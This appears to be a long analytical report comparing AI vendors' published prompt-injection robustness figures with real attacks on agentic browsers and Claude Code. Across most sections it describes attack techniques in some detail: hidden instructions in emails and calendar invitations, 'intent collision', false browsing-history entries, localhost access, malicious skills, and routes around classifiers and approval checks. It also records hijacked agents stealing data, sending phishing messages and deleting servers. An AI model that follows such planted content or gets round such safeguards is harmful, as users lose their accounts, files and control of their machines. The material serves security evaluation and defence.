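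Reporters have sometimes confused these tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attackers in an older Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt and 63 per cent with 100. VentureBeat presented the same numbers as coding results, but Anthropic's coding results for Opus 4.5 were far lower. The 63 per cent figure probably included jailbreaks and attacks by the user. In February, Anthropic reported a 16.5 per cent success rate after 100 attempts for indirect injections alone, with corrected grading and no extended thinking.

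### How OpenAI described its tests of Atlas

OpenAI's December 2025 post on Atlas describes its method in more detail than its results. The company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the browser's agent, rewarding it for attempts that succeeded. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning. The attacker then revises the injection several times before settling on a final version. Outside researchers can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over them.

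OpenAI reported that the attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that the attacks included strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

The post does not say how often the attacker succeeded before or after the update, so readers cannot judge how much the update improved Atlas or whether Atlas was safer than Claude for Chrome. OpenAI probably had this data, since the attacker learned from its successes and failures. The company called the early results promising but said that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It advised users to keep the agent logged out where possible and to give it narrow instructions.

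On a general page about prompt injection, OpenAI lists other protections, including monitoring, link checks and a bounty for new attacks. Rehberger and Zenity had both bypassed ChatGPT's check on image addresses in August 2025, but this doesn't contradict OpenAI's page, which says only that such checks help to keep data secure. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI also reported how well GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks, but that doesn't measure resistance to prompt injection.

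### Google, Microsoft and Perplexity

Google gave no test results in its replies to AgentFlayer and to HiddenLayer's attack on Gemini. The 6.66 per cent figure for Gemini 3.5 Flash comes from a competitor and applies to the model. It does not cover Gemini in Chrome or the Gemini assistant in users' email.

In 2024, Microsoft researchers published attack success rates for models that used marking of outside text as a defence. These rates were not measured on Copilot, which does more than the models tested and has other defences. In its responses to Brave and Cato Networks, Perplexity discussed repairs to particular flaws in Comet but gave no measure of how well the browser resisted other attacks.

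### Why a model's rate differs from a product's rate

The flaw Rehberger found in Claude Code, which could leak a password through an unapproved network command, shows the difference. Suppose the model follows one planted instruction in 200. In the flawed version, the software runs the command whenever the model requests it, so about one attack in 200 steals a password. If the software asks the developer first, the model still follows one instruction in 200, but fewer passwords leak because the developer must also approve the command.

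Conversely, a model that resists 99.5 per cent of injections becomes more dangerous if the vendor adds a tool that lets it send email without approval, even though a test of how often it follows injections would give the same result as before.

Anthropic called its results for models without safeguards "a lower bound for the practical robustness of the deployed systems". This is true if everything else in the product either blocks attacks or has no effect. But products also contain mistakes, such as the allow-list in Claude Code. Manifold Security's forged clicks needed no injection, so a model that resisted every injection in testing would have left Claude for Chrome just as exposed to them.

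Anthropic's browser tests come closer to measuring a product because they run the model inside Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, and use software to check whether each attack achieved its goal. But the results cover only the attack routes in the test scenarios. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, yet with safeguards on, Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Mythos 5 and a 0.3 per cent attack success rate for Fable 5. It judged all the successful attacks to be low severity.

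### Which claims did the campaigns contradict?

None of the campaigns disproved a published attack success rate. LayerX reported in January 2026 that its BioShocking attack worked on Claude for Chrome, whose latest published rate was then 1.4 per cent. LayerX did not say how many attempts it had made, so its result is compatible with that rate. The finding raises the question of whether Anthropic's test included web pages that misrepresent the agent's task as a game.

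Vendors' fixes were easier to check than their published attack success rates. Brave said Perplexity's first fix to Comet was inadequate, and LayerX said the same of Anthropic's patch for BioShocking. AWS's statement that an attack on Kiro required local access also understated the risk.

Two of Anthropic's broader claims conflict with its own figures or describe them incompletely. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (reposted in Willison, 2026). Opus 5 had the best results in computer use and on the Gray Swan benchmark, but without safeguards, Sonnet 5 had lower attack success rates than Opus 5 in coding (0.31 per cent) and browsing (0.93 per cent). The system card claims only that Opus 5 is the most robust Opus model. Anthropic had similarly described the Mythos models as its most resilient to date, although attacks on Mythos 5 without safeguards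 succeeded in 29.7 per cent of browser attempts, almost as often as on Opus 4.8.

By contrast, neither OpenAI, in its account of Atlas, nor Google, in its description of layered defences, had claimed a particular level of resistance. The attacks on their products showed that the defences could fail, as OpenAI had already said they could.

Most vendor statements that came up in the Month of AI Bugs also included no measurement that a working attack could contradict. They were warnings, lists of fixed versions and replies to reports. An injection rate would have been irrelevant to Anthropic's filesystem server, because the flaw was not a prompt injection.

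Of the 15 products, Claude Code comes closest to having a relevant figure, but Anthropic published it too late to compare with Rehberger's finding. Anthropic introduced its adaptive coding test with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, three months after his post and five months after the fix. The test also would not have shown that the software allowed ping to run without approval, because it measured the model's response to injections.

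## August 2026: PleaseFix and the next year's conference talks

In its PleaseFix research, Zenity attacked finished browsers logged in to live services such as Gmail, WhatsApp and Amazon, whereas vendors had measured how often models followed planted instructions in simulated tasks. Michael Bargury and his colleague Stav Cohen presented the research at Black Hat on 5 August 2026, a year after the AgentFlayer talk. It covered Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge. According to The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts* (2026), Zenity found more than 20 flaws in these products.

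The name PleaseFix comes from ClickFix, a scam that tricks people into running harmful commands. A PleaseFix attack tricks an AI agent instead. Zenity (2026) introduced the name in a press release on 3 March, when it published its attacks on Comet, five months before the talk.

### Comet and the calendar invitation

The attacks on Comet began with an ordinary-looking calendar invitation that contained hidden instructions. When the user asked Comet to accept it, the agent followed the instructions to a hostile website that contained more. Comet then opened files on the user's computer and sent their contents to the attacker, while the user saw only the result they had asked for.

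A second version targeted 1Password, a password manager. If the user had left it unlocked, Comet could open it and read the stored passwords. SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026) reported that the agent could also change the master password and collect the account's recovery details, which would let the attacker take over the account. The attack did not need a flaw in 1Password, because the program could not distinguish the agent from the user.

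Zenity Labs and *PerplexedBrowser* give these dates for the file attack:

- **22 October 2025.** Zenity reported the flaw, which Perplexity rated critical.
- **23 January 2026.** Perplexity released a fix that stopped the agent from opening local files.
- **27 January.** Zenity reported a way around the fix and extended its deadline from 90 days to 120.
- **11 February.** Perplexity released a second fix.
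- **13 February.** Zenity confirmed that the second fix worked.
- **3 March.** Zenity published, 132 days after its report.

Perplexity handled this report better than it handled HashJack, which it had at first dismissed. It added stricter confirmation for sensitive actions and let companies turn the agent off on chosen sites. 1Password said the problem was in Perplexity's browser, but it gave its users new options, such as turning off automatic sign-in.

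Both fixes were hard boundaries in Comet's code, but Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports that the researchers got past the block twice, each time by writing a file's address in a form the block did not recognise. The dates above cover only the first bypass. Zenity apparently found the second after confirming the February fix, and has not said whether Perplexity also fixed it.

The Comet bypasses fit Bargury's earlier view that hard boundaries fail through bugs, which developers can fix. Zenity is now more pessimistic and concludes that an agent that follows untrusted instructions can almost always reach the same destination another way. Two mistakes in one address filter are weak evidence for so broad a claim. Letting the agent open only ordinary web addresses would probably have stopped both bypasses, but it would also have stopped Comet from reading PDFs saved on the user's computer.

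### Five browsers, several different attacks

The table gives one main demonstration for each browser. It draws on Zenity's overview and technical posts, and on OpenAI's reply to the press.

| Browser | Planted content | Demonstrated result | Date of report | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Email | Stolen Gmail messages, shared Google Drive, takeover of Slack, X and Claude accounts | 27 December 2025 and 12 January 2026 | Closed the first report as "Informative", ruled the second ineligible |
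| Comet | Calendar invitation | Stolen local files, takeover of a 1Password account | 22 October 2025 | Rated the file attack critical, fixed it in January and February 2026 |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Comment under a post on X | Phishing messages on WhatsApp, an Amazon order | 11 January 2026 | Acknowledged the risk on 17 February, later said it had deployed an update |
| Gemini in Chrome | False entries in the browsing history | Deletion of servers in the user's Amazon cloud account | Not stated | Not stated |
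| Copilot in Edge | False entries in the browsing history | Leak of the user's browsing history | Not stated | Not stated |

Only the attack on Claude started with an email, although Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* (2026) had a headline about five browsers "hijacked by a single email". Zenity tailored each attack to the browser's capabilities, so the results show how much harm each browser might cause but are a poor basis for ranking the browsers. Zenity also published no success rates.

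The false history entries resemble the false memories that Rehberger planted in ChatGPT in 2024. The attacker uses an old browser feature to add pages the user never visited to the browsing history, and the agent later reads the history and treats it as fact about the user. On Atlas, the same technique led the agent to give the attacker access to a private GitHub repository. Adding the false entries takes one click, by either the user or the agent, although Zenity describes all its attacks as needing no human intervention.

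Another group of attacks used localhost, the address through which a computer reaches programs running on itself. Developers' tools often accept connections from localhost with few checks because developers assume that only the machine's owner can make them. Zenity reported that Comet opened localhost pages freely. Gemini and Edge had blocks against this, but the researchers quickly got around them. On Comet and Gemini, they then took control of the machine through tools the victim had installed, and on Edge they damaged a database.

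These are the most serious results in the campaign, but they depend on the victim running particular developer tools, which most people don't use. The evidence on Gemini and Edge is also the weakest, because Zenity covered them in only a few sentences of its overview, while it published long technical accounts of its work on Comet, Claude and Atlas.

### Claude in Chrome and the reports Anthropic closed

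Claude's browser extension can run code inside any page, which had made it the most dangerous product Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack in which the user asks Claude to summarise recent emails, one of which contains the attacker's hidden instructions. Claude refused to run code that looked harmful, so the researchers disguised the code as something routine. The code then copied the inbox to their server while Claude wrote the summary.

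The researchers used their control of the inbox to get into the victim's other accounts. They requested sign-in codes and password resets for Slack, X and Claude, then collected the emails as they arrived. Many services treat anyone who can read a user's email as that user, which Brave's attack on Comet had also exploited a year earlier. The researchers also got Claude to share every file in the victim's Google Drive with them, which changing the password would not undo.

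In Claude's "ask before acting" mode, Claude proposes a plan and the user approves the sites it may use. Zenity Labs found that the code tool ran without this approval, so the mode did not protect the inbox. The attack on Google Drive did require the user to approve a reasonable-looking plan, so Zenity's claim that the victim does nothing is too strong for that part of the attack.

Zenity sent its first report through HackerOne on 27 December 2025. Anthropic closed it a month later as "Informative", a label for reports that need no immediate action. Within a day, HackerOne closed the second report, which described the account takeovers, as a duplicate of the first. Anthropic then told Zenity that the report was not eligible for its disclosure programme. Zenity wrote in August that the risks persisted, and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also described them as unpatched.

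Anthropic treated another report on the same extension very differently. The security company Koi reported a flaw on 26 December, one day before Zenity's report, and Anthropic fixed it on 15 January. The flaw let a hostile website take control of the extension and steal access to the user's Gmail and Google Drive. The possible harm was similar to what Zenity described, but the cause was a conventional mistake in how the extension accepted messages from websites, which Anthropic could correct in its own code.

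The difference is partly understandable, since no single change will stop a model from following planted text. But Zenity also found that the extension could run code on a page without the user's approval. Anthropic could change that, just as vendors of coding agents added approval prompts after Rehberger's reports, so "Informative" is a hard verdict to defend for that finding.

### How a planted request merges with the user's

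Zenity calls its main technique intent collision. The planted text makes the attacker's task look like part of the user's, rather than telling the agent to ignore the user as the crudest injections do. The agent combines the two tasks into one plan and carries out the attacker's steps while apparently still working for the user.

In the attack on Atlas, for example, a user reading a popular thread on X asks the agent to sign them up for a newsletter that the post mentions. A comment by the attacker sends the agent to a professional-looking sign-up page. According to Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*, the page presents further tasks as required sign-up steps that take place in a practice copy of WhatsApp. The agent opens the user's real WhatsApp account and sends a phishing message to every contact.

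The Indian Express reported that the message invited those contacts to sign up for the newsletter too, so the attack could spread from one victim to the next. It would spread only through contacts who also gave the task to a vulnerable agent. Rehberger's AgentHopper virus had a similar limit, but a message from a friend is more likely to get a response than a file in a code project.

*PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026), the abstract of a talk for the LABScon security conference, calls intent collision a "universal technique". The method was in use before it had this name. In his 2025 attack on Devin, Rehberger offered the agent a support tool that seemed relevant to the problem it was investigating. LayerX told agents that their task was a game, much like telling Atlas that WhatsApp was a practice copy. Zenity's contribution was to show how well the method works against safeguards meant to infer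 what the user wants.

Atlas had several safeguards. Two classifiers examined web pages, one for signs of a malicious site and one for planted instructions. Another check assessed whether the user meant the agent to act on a sensitive site such as WhatsApp. OpenAI had also instructed the model to ask before sending a message. The researchers found that the page classifiers examined only a small part of a page at once and worked poorly in languages other than English, and they got past the other two safeguards by making the attacker's task look more like something the user had already agreed to.

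All four were soft boundaries. Even the request for confirmation was one, because the model controlled whether it appeared. Text that misled the model could also prevent the request.

Brave had recommended that browsers compare each planned action with the user's request. This check would catch instructions unrelated to the task, but an intent collision makes the attacker's instruction look like part of the task. The check would be more reliable if the browser inferred the user's intention only from what the user had typed. For example, a request to sign up for a newsletter does not normally involve messaging everyone in an address book, even if the sign-up page lists that as a step.

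### The order that Amazon's assistant placed

In the second demonstration, another comment on X led Atlas to the user's Amazon account. The agent added a tablet to the basket, changed the delivery address to the researchers' own, and stopped at the button that places the order. Zenity Labs tried for a couple of days to get past this but failed, because OpenAI's code prevented the agent from pressing the button.

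The researchers then had Atlas open a conversation with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and ask it to complete the purchase. Rufus placed the order, although it told the buyer to expect an Xbox. The request came from a logged-in customer's browser, and Rufus handled it as Amazon had designed it to, without having been attacked itself.

OpenAI's boundary covered the button for placing an order, but customers could now also buy through a shop's assistant. OpenAI could hardly keep a list of every such assistant and what each can do. It could require the user's approval before Atlas sends anything on a shopping site, but that would interrupt users who are asking harmless questions about a product. Amazon is better placed to stop this attack, since it could ask the account holder to confirm any order that Rufus places, especially one going to a new address.

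The 1Password attack exposed a similar gap. In both cases, a second company had built its product assuming that whoever uses a logged-in account is the customer. An agentic browser makes that assumption unsafe for every service the user is logged in to, including those whose owners have never considered prompt injection.

### Was Atlas the best-protected browser?

Zenity Labs called Atlas "the most hardened agentic browser we have tested". The page that had worked against Comet failed on Atlas, which recognised it as suspicious and refused to continue. The researchers needed a more convincing website and had to find a weakness in each safeguard in turn. The extra work would discourage some attackers, and others might give themselves away while experimenting.

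The praise for Atlas also helps Zenity's argument, because if intent collision works on the hardest target, it looks like a problem with every agentic browser. Zenity sells a product that monitors agents, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Independent tests do not clearly show that Atlas is more secure than other browsers. It resisted HashJack, but it was the only browser from which Roesner and Kohlbrenner managed to steal data.

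These results are compatible if "hardened" describes the limits that OpenAI's software placed on the agent. Atlas could not open files on the user's computer or reach localhost, and Zenity did not report taking over a computer through it. The demonstrations on Atlas did real harm, but only in the user's online accounts. The researchers did take over a computer through Comet, which gave its agent more access. The model in Atlas may be no better than its rivals at resisting planted text, but an attacker who misleads it can do less.

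The time a skilled team needs to defeat a product also matters less once the work is done, because the findings can be reused. The researchers had to find each weakness in Atlas only once and could then apply most of what they had learned to the Amazon attack. An attacker could likewise leave the same comment under many popular posts. This favours limiting what the agent can reach, since those limits still apply after someone finds wording that misleads the model.

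### Did OpenAI fix the flaw?

OpenAI took 37 days to acknowledge Zenity's report on Atlas. In its reply, OpenAI accepted that there were "meaningful risks" and described resistance to prompt injection as an active area of work. Zenity Labs wrote in August that there was no patch, because the browser is meant to read pages and act on them.

An OpenAI spokesperson, however, told Wired that the company had deployed an update earlier in the year "to address the issue", according to The Indian Express. Both companies may be right, since OpenAI could have trained the model against this attack or improved its classifiers, and Zenity would not count either change as fixing the underlying design. Neither company published a test of the original attack on the updated browser, so outsiders cannot tell whether the attack still worked in August.

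Some product changes made agents more useful to both users and attackers. In its *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes for 24 February, a week after acknowledging the report, OpenAI announced that the agent had become more persistent at repetitive tasks, such as working through hundreds of emails. A more persistent agent would also send more phishing messages if an attacker hijacked it.

Atlas stopped working four days after the talk. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* had set the date, 9 August, and the company had planned the announcement for a month earlier. OpenAI did not give security as the reason. It moved the agent's functions into the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, and the spokesperson said Atlas's protections extended to the new app's browser features. Zenity's published results do not cover that app, so they are no longer direct evidence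 about a product OpenAI offers.

### What "intended behaviour" means

CTech reported that some of the five vendors had issued fixes and others had argued that their browsers were working as intended, but it did not identify which vendors had done which. Perplexity and OpenAI announced changes, so the vendors that defended the behaviour were probably among Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Google had used the same defence for HashJack. It is unclear from the label Anthropic gave Zenity's report whether the behaviour was intended.

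The vendors' position is closer to Bargury's than it first appears. In his LABScon abstract, he lists the abilities that made each attack possible, including Claude's code tool and Comet's access to files, and concludes, "These are design choices, not vulnerabilities." Zenity had called PleaseFix a family of critical vulnerabilities in its March press release. Either description can be defended, because a vendor may intend its agent to run code on any page without intending to let a stranger control that code through an email.

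A vendor that accepts a report as a vulnerability has a process for fixing it, with a deadline and perhaps a CVE number. If the vendor calls the behavior a design choice, users must first learn of the risk and then decide whether to accept it. Perplexity's block on local files shows that a vendor can reverse a design choice when a demonstration is alarming enough.

Cohen told Notebookcheck that users should think of an AI browser as an employee who is already logged in to their accounts. He advised them to assume that someone will hijack the agent and to remove any access it does not need. His advice agrees with the University of Washington study, in which browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. But a browser without access to the user's email or work accounts cannot do many of the tasks its makers advertise.

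### Zenity's results in 2025 and 2026

The same company ran both campaigns and Bargury presented both, which makes them easier to compare than most.

| | AgentFlayer, August 2025 | PleaseFix, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products attacked | Six, mainly enterprise assistants | Five agentic browsers |
| Where the planted text arrived | Documents, emails, calendar invitations, support requests | Emails, calendar invitations, social media comments, browsing history |
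| What the agent could reach | Services that a user or company had connected | Any site where the user was logged in, and sometimes the computer itself |
| Most serious results | Stolen keys and customer records, altered contact details | Account takeovers, control of the computer, deleted servers |
| Vendors that announced fixes or new defences | OpenAI, Microsoft (for Copilot Studio), Salesforce, Google | Perplexity, OpenAI |

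The attacks had more serious results mostly because the products could do more. In 2025 the attacks on Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot produced bad advice, and an employee still had to act on it by clicking the link or paying the wrong account. In 2026 Google's and Microsoft's browser agents took actions on their own. These were different products with different purposes, so the more serious results do not mean that either company's models had become easier to fool.

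The vendors' safeguards appear to have improved. In 2025 the researchers' main obstacle on ChatGPT was its check on image addresses. On Atlas they faced several separate checks and one boundary they never broke. In the LABScon abstract, Bargury also credits some vendors with "creative engineering" that made the researchers' work difficult. But Zenity did not record how many attempts its attacks took in either year, and its team had another year's experience by 2026, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

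The split among vendors hardly changed. Zenity announced in 2025 that some had issued patches while others considered the behaviour intended, and Zenity (2026) made almost the same statement in its recap of the second conference. The public record of vendors' replies got worse. Bargury published several replies verbatim in 2025, but in its 2026 overview Zenity says only that it told Google and Microsoft about the attacks that used localhost. Without dates or replies, readers cannot judge whether those two companies acted reasonably.

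### Attacks through agent skills

Bargury gave a second Black Hat talk with Tamir Ishay Sharbat, his co-presenter from 2025, on malicious skills that users install themselves. A skill is a package of instructions and files that an agent uses to do a particular job. Zenity found that attackers had copied legitimate skills on skills.sh, a public registry run by the software company Vercel. The copies worked normally at first, but the attackers later added instructions telling agents to search developers' machines for passwords and cloud access keys.

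This is better evidence of real attacks than the unsupported claim that Zenity's chief executive had made a year earlier. Vercel and GitHub removed the listings within hours of hearing about them. Zenity said the affected family of skills had been installed well over a million times. That is not a count of victims, because some people may have installed a skill before the attackers changed it, and not every agent would have followed the new instructions.

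Zenity responded with a free service, AI Total, which runs a skill on an isolated machine containing fake secrets and records what the skill does. This can catch behaviour that is hard to spot by reading the files. It would not have caught these copies while they were still harmless, so someone would have to repeat the test after every update. An attacker could also write instructions that take effect only on a particular kind of machine.

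A third session, by Ben Hanson, covered eight assumptions that underlie modern security controls but fail when the system is adaptive and pursues goals. The talk was meant to help security managers recognise controls that cannot work because of how they are built, and design controls that limit the causes of a problem instead of responding to its symptoms.

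## July to December 2026: a reported rate of zero and a working attack

Two days after Zenity's PleaseFix talk, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would stop asking developers to approve most of its actions. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, where a classifier decides whether to allow each action. Anthropic cited a test to support the change, in which all 720 prompt injection attempts had failed. Before the end of August, Rehberger had an attack that worked on Claude Code in most of his attempts.

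### A classifier in place of the approval prompt

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the classifier checks every tool call for actions that are destructive, can't be undone, or affect something outside the user's environment. When it blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to approval prompts.

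Auto mode also has two defences against prompt injection. A scanner checks web pages, files and tool results, and adds a warning for Claude if something looks like an attempt to take control. The classifier then checks that Claude's actions match what the user wanted. The user's allow-list still applies, but auto mode ignores any entry broad enough to let Claude run arbitrary code.

Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve data theft, and calls this kind of rule a "hard deny". The rule works only if the classifier recognises an action as data theft, so it is still a soft boundary. The approval prompt was a hard boundary, but it depended on the developer noticing that something was wrong.

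Anthropic's evidence suggests that developers rarely noticed dangerous commands in permission prompts. Users approved 97 per cent of the permission prompts in Claude Code, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers blocked it 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers' blocking rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

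The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real developers and may have been less careful. But the gap is large, and the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Having them review everything auto mode approved would therefore have added little protection.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

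### The test by Trajectory Labs

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available on 17 July against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that it had kept from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm outside the test, such as stolen data or financial fraud.

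| Model and setting | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |
| The latest Claude models, permission checks off | About 2 of 2,160 | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with automatic review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with full access | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

Anthropic published the rates, and the counts for OpenAI's model follow from them. The count of two depends on the 0.09 per cent average covering the same three Claude models.

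The second row makes the first much less informative about auto mode, because the Claude models had resisted almost every attack without it. Auto mode had only about two successful attacks left to prevent, and a fall from two to none could easily be luck. The Codex results are better evidence that automatic review can help, since the success rate of attacks on Codex fell by more than two-thirds when OpenAI's version was on.

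Anthropic advised readers to treat the results as a measure of the underlying model. Trajectory Labs had connected both products to a browser through its own software, which left out the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. Anthropic also noted that OpenAI had since released a new version of its automatic review, which could change the comparison.

The AI safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier more directly by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and checking whether the classifier caught them. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Part of the final test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement was not limited to the examples Apollo had shared. Apollo had designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and Anthropic warned that the 7 per cent figure did not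 apply to ordinary use. The classifier still misses some determined attacks, so the model itself must rarely follow them.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) called the Trajectory Labs test an "independent evaluation", as Anthropic had. The test was partly independent, because Trajectory Labs kept its scenarios secret from Anthropic. But Anthropic paid for the work and announced the result alongside a product change that the result supported.

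### Two zeros for Opus 5

The result is easy to confuse with the Opus 5 system card's reported rate of zero for browser use, which also depended on safeguards called auto mode. The card's separate coding test recorded successful attacks.

| | Trajectory Labs | System card, browser | System card, coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of test | 72 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each |
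| Source of the attacks | Trajectory Labs | Professional testers hired by Anthropic | Gray Swan's automated attacker |
| Success without safeguards | 0.09%, average for the latest Claude models | 3.70% | 0.56% |
| Success with safeguards | 0% | 0% | 0.18% |

Against an unprotected model, the system card's attacks from professional testers succeeded about 40 times as often as those from Trajectory Labs, and its attacks from Gray Swan about six times as often. The tests differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that Anthropic promoted auto mode with the result from the easiest of the three tests.

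The coding test is probably closer to a developer's risk from a persistent attacker, and some attacks in that test succeeded even with safeguards on. The system card does not establish that those safeguards were identical to auto mode in Claude Code, so the 0.18 per cent figure does not directly correct the reported rate of zero.

### "Pretty much mitigated every attack"

In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that "no attack in an independent evaluation was successful against any of our models", which accurately describes the result. It also warned that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

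Two Anthropic employees made stronger claims elsewhere. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) quoted Cat Wu as saying in July that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar later suggested that Anthropic should have titled the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

Willison agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to approve one action after another, but wanted more independent confirmation that it stopped prompt injection. He described a possible attack involving a malicious software package and could not see how any version of auto mode would prevent it. He had predicted a coding agent security disaster in 2026 and wrote that he would like to be proved wrong.

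### Rehberger's fifteen runs

On 26 August, Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported an attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. He wanted to test the published rate of zero against a targeted attack. The user asked only for a summary of a web page, but after a series of individually reasonable steps, Claude Code ran the attacker's code.

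He tested three versions of the attack five times each. According to the blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the main version worked three times, and two configurations of another version worked three and four times. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quoted him calling the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that Sonnet 5, another of the models that recorded zero, had also run an attacker's code in auto mode in research by Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute. The article says they attacked OpenAI's Codex in the same way.

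In a few of Rehberger's runs, auto mode made matters worse. Its classifier had let the attack start, but when Claude noticed that something was wrong and tried to stop the malicious program, the classifier blocked the command. A classifier can treat stopping a program as destructive if it has not identified the program as malicious.

Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed and closed his report as "Informative", the label it had given Zenity's first report on Claude in Chrome. Rehberger's paraphrase is the only public account of Anthropic's reasoning. According to him, Anthropic said that auto mode exists for convenience, relies on a "best-effort classifier" and does not guarantee security. Anthropic did not expect the classifier to catch a determined attack built from harmless-looking steps, and regarded isolation and limits on network access as the real boundary.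 It did not answer The Register's request for comment.

### An attack without a planted instruction

Rehberger called his attack an indirect prompt injection. In a 30 August update to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), Willison decided that the term did not quite fit, accepting a reader's point that Claude had never followed a malicious instruction from the website. He called it a "confused environment attack" instead, in which the files and responses around the agent lead it to do something harmful.

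On this view, the attack falls outside what Trajectory Labs set out to measure, since all 72 of its scenarios were indirect prompt injections. This view also helps explain why auto mode failed. A scanner for planted instructions finds nothing if there are none, and a classifier that compares actions with the user's request has no mismatch to flag if the actions look like sensible steps toward that request.

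But users lose control of the computer whether or not the attack uses instructions, and Anthropic had described auto mode as a check on harmful actions in general. Wu's claim that Anthropic had mitigated almost every attack was also not limited to attacks that use instructions.

Zenity's intent collision had exploited a similar weakness by making the attacker's task look like part of the user's. Rehberger went further by leaving the user's task unchanged. Even a check that compared Claude's actions only with the user's original words might have approved each step, because each helped produce the summary.

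### What 0 in 720 and 4 in 5 can establish

The true attack success rate could be above zero even though all 720 attempts failed. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and no attempt affects another, the chance that all 720 fail is (1 − *p*)^720, which equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.42 per cent. At any higher rate, a test would record no successes less than one time in 20, so 0.42 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

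The 720 attempts were not independent, however, because Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times with the same task and the same attack. If an attack either always works on a model or never does, repeating it adds no information, so the test has only 72 useful results and the upper bound rises to about 4 per cent. But a model's responses vary between runs, so the repetitions add some information, and the appropriate bound probably lies between 4 per cent and the bound for 720 independent attempts.

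Rehberger's sample was much smaller, so his rates are far less precise:

| Result | Observed rate | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 720, if all attempts are independent | 0% | 0 to 0.4% |
| 0 of 72, if repetitions add nothing | 0% | 0 to 4% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 15 to 95% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 28 to 99% |

The attack that headlines credited with an "80 per cent" success rate could therefore work less than a third of the time or almost never fail. That figure was also the best of three results, and the best of several small samples tends to be partly luck. Across all three versions, Rehberger succeeded in ten of 15 attempts.

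Even so, his attack was clearly more effective than those in the test. If it had worked only 4 per cent of the time, the chance of three or more successes in a given set of five runs would have been about 6 in 10,000. A larger sample would give a more accurate rate but would hardly change the conclusion that the attack works often enough to be dangerous.

### Why both results can be true

Trajectory Labs measured the average success of a fixed set of attacks, while Rehberger measured attacks he had designed for the purpose. An average can be very low even when one attack is highly effective.

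If 1,000 attacks are possible, and one works 80 per cent of the time while the others never work, the average success rate is 0.08 per cent. A tester who picked 72 of the attacks at random would have a 93 per cent chance of missing the working one and recording a success rate of zero. An attacker who found it could use it on everyone and succeed 80 per cent of the time.

Real attackers can subscribe to Claude Code, try attacks on their own machines and keep whatever works, rather than picking at random. Trajectory Labs had developed its attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, so they were new to every model in its results, as Anthropic pointed out. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes the test easier for the models to withstand than an attack by someone who has practised on the current version.

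The statistical upper bounds also apply only to attacks like the 72 in the test, not to techniques that Trajectory Labs left out. Running each of the 72 scenarios a thousand times would narrow the estimate for those scenarios but provide no information about Rehberger's attack.

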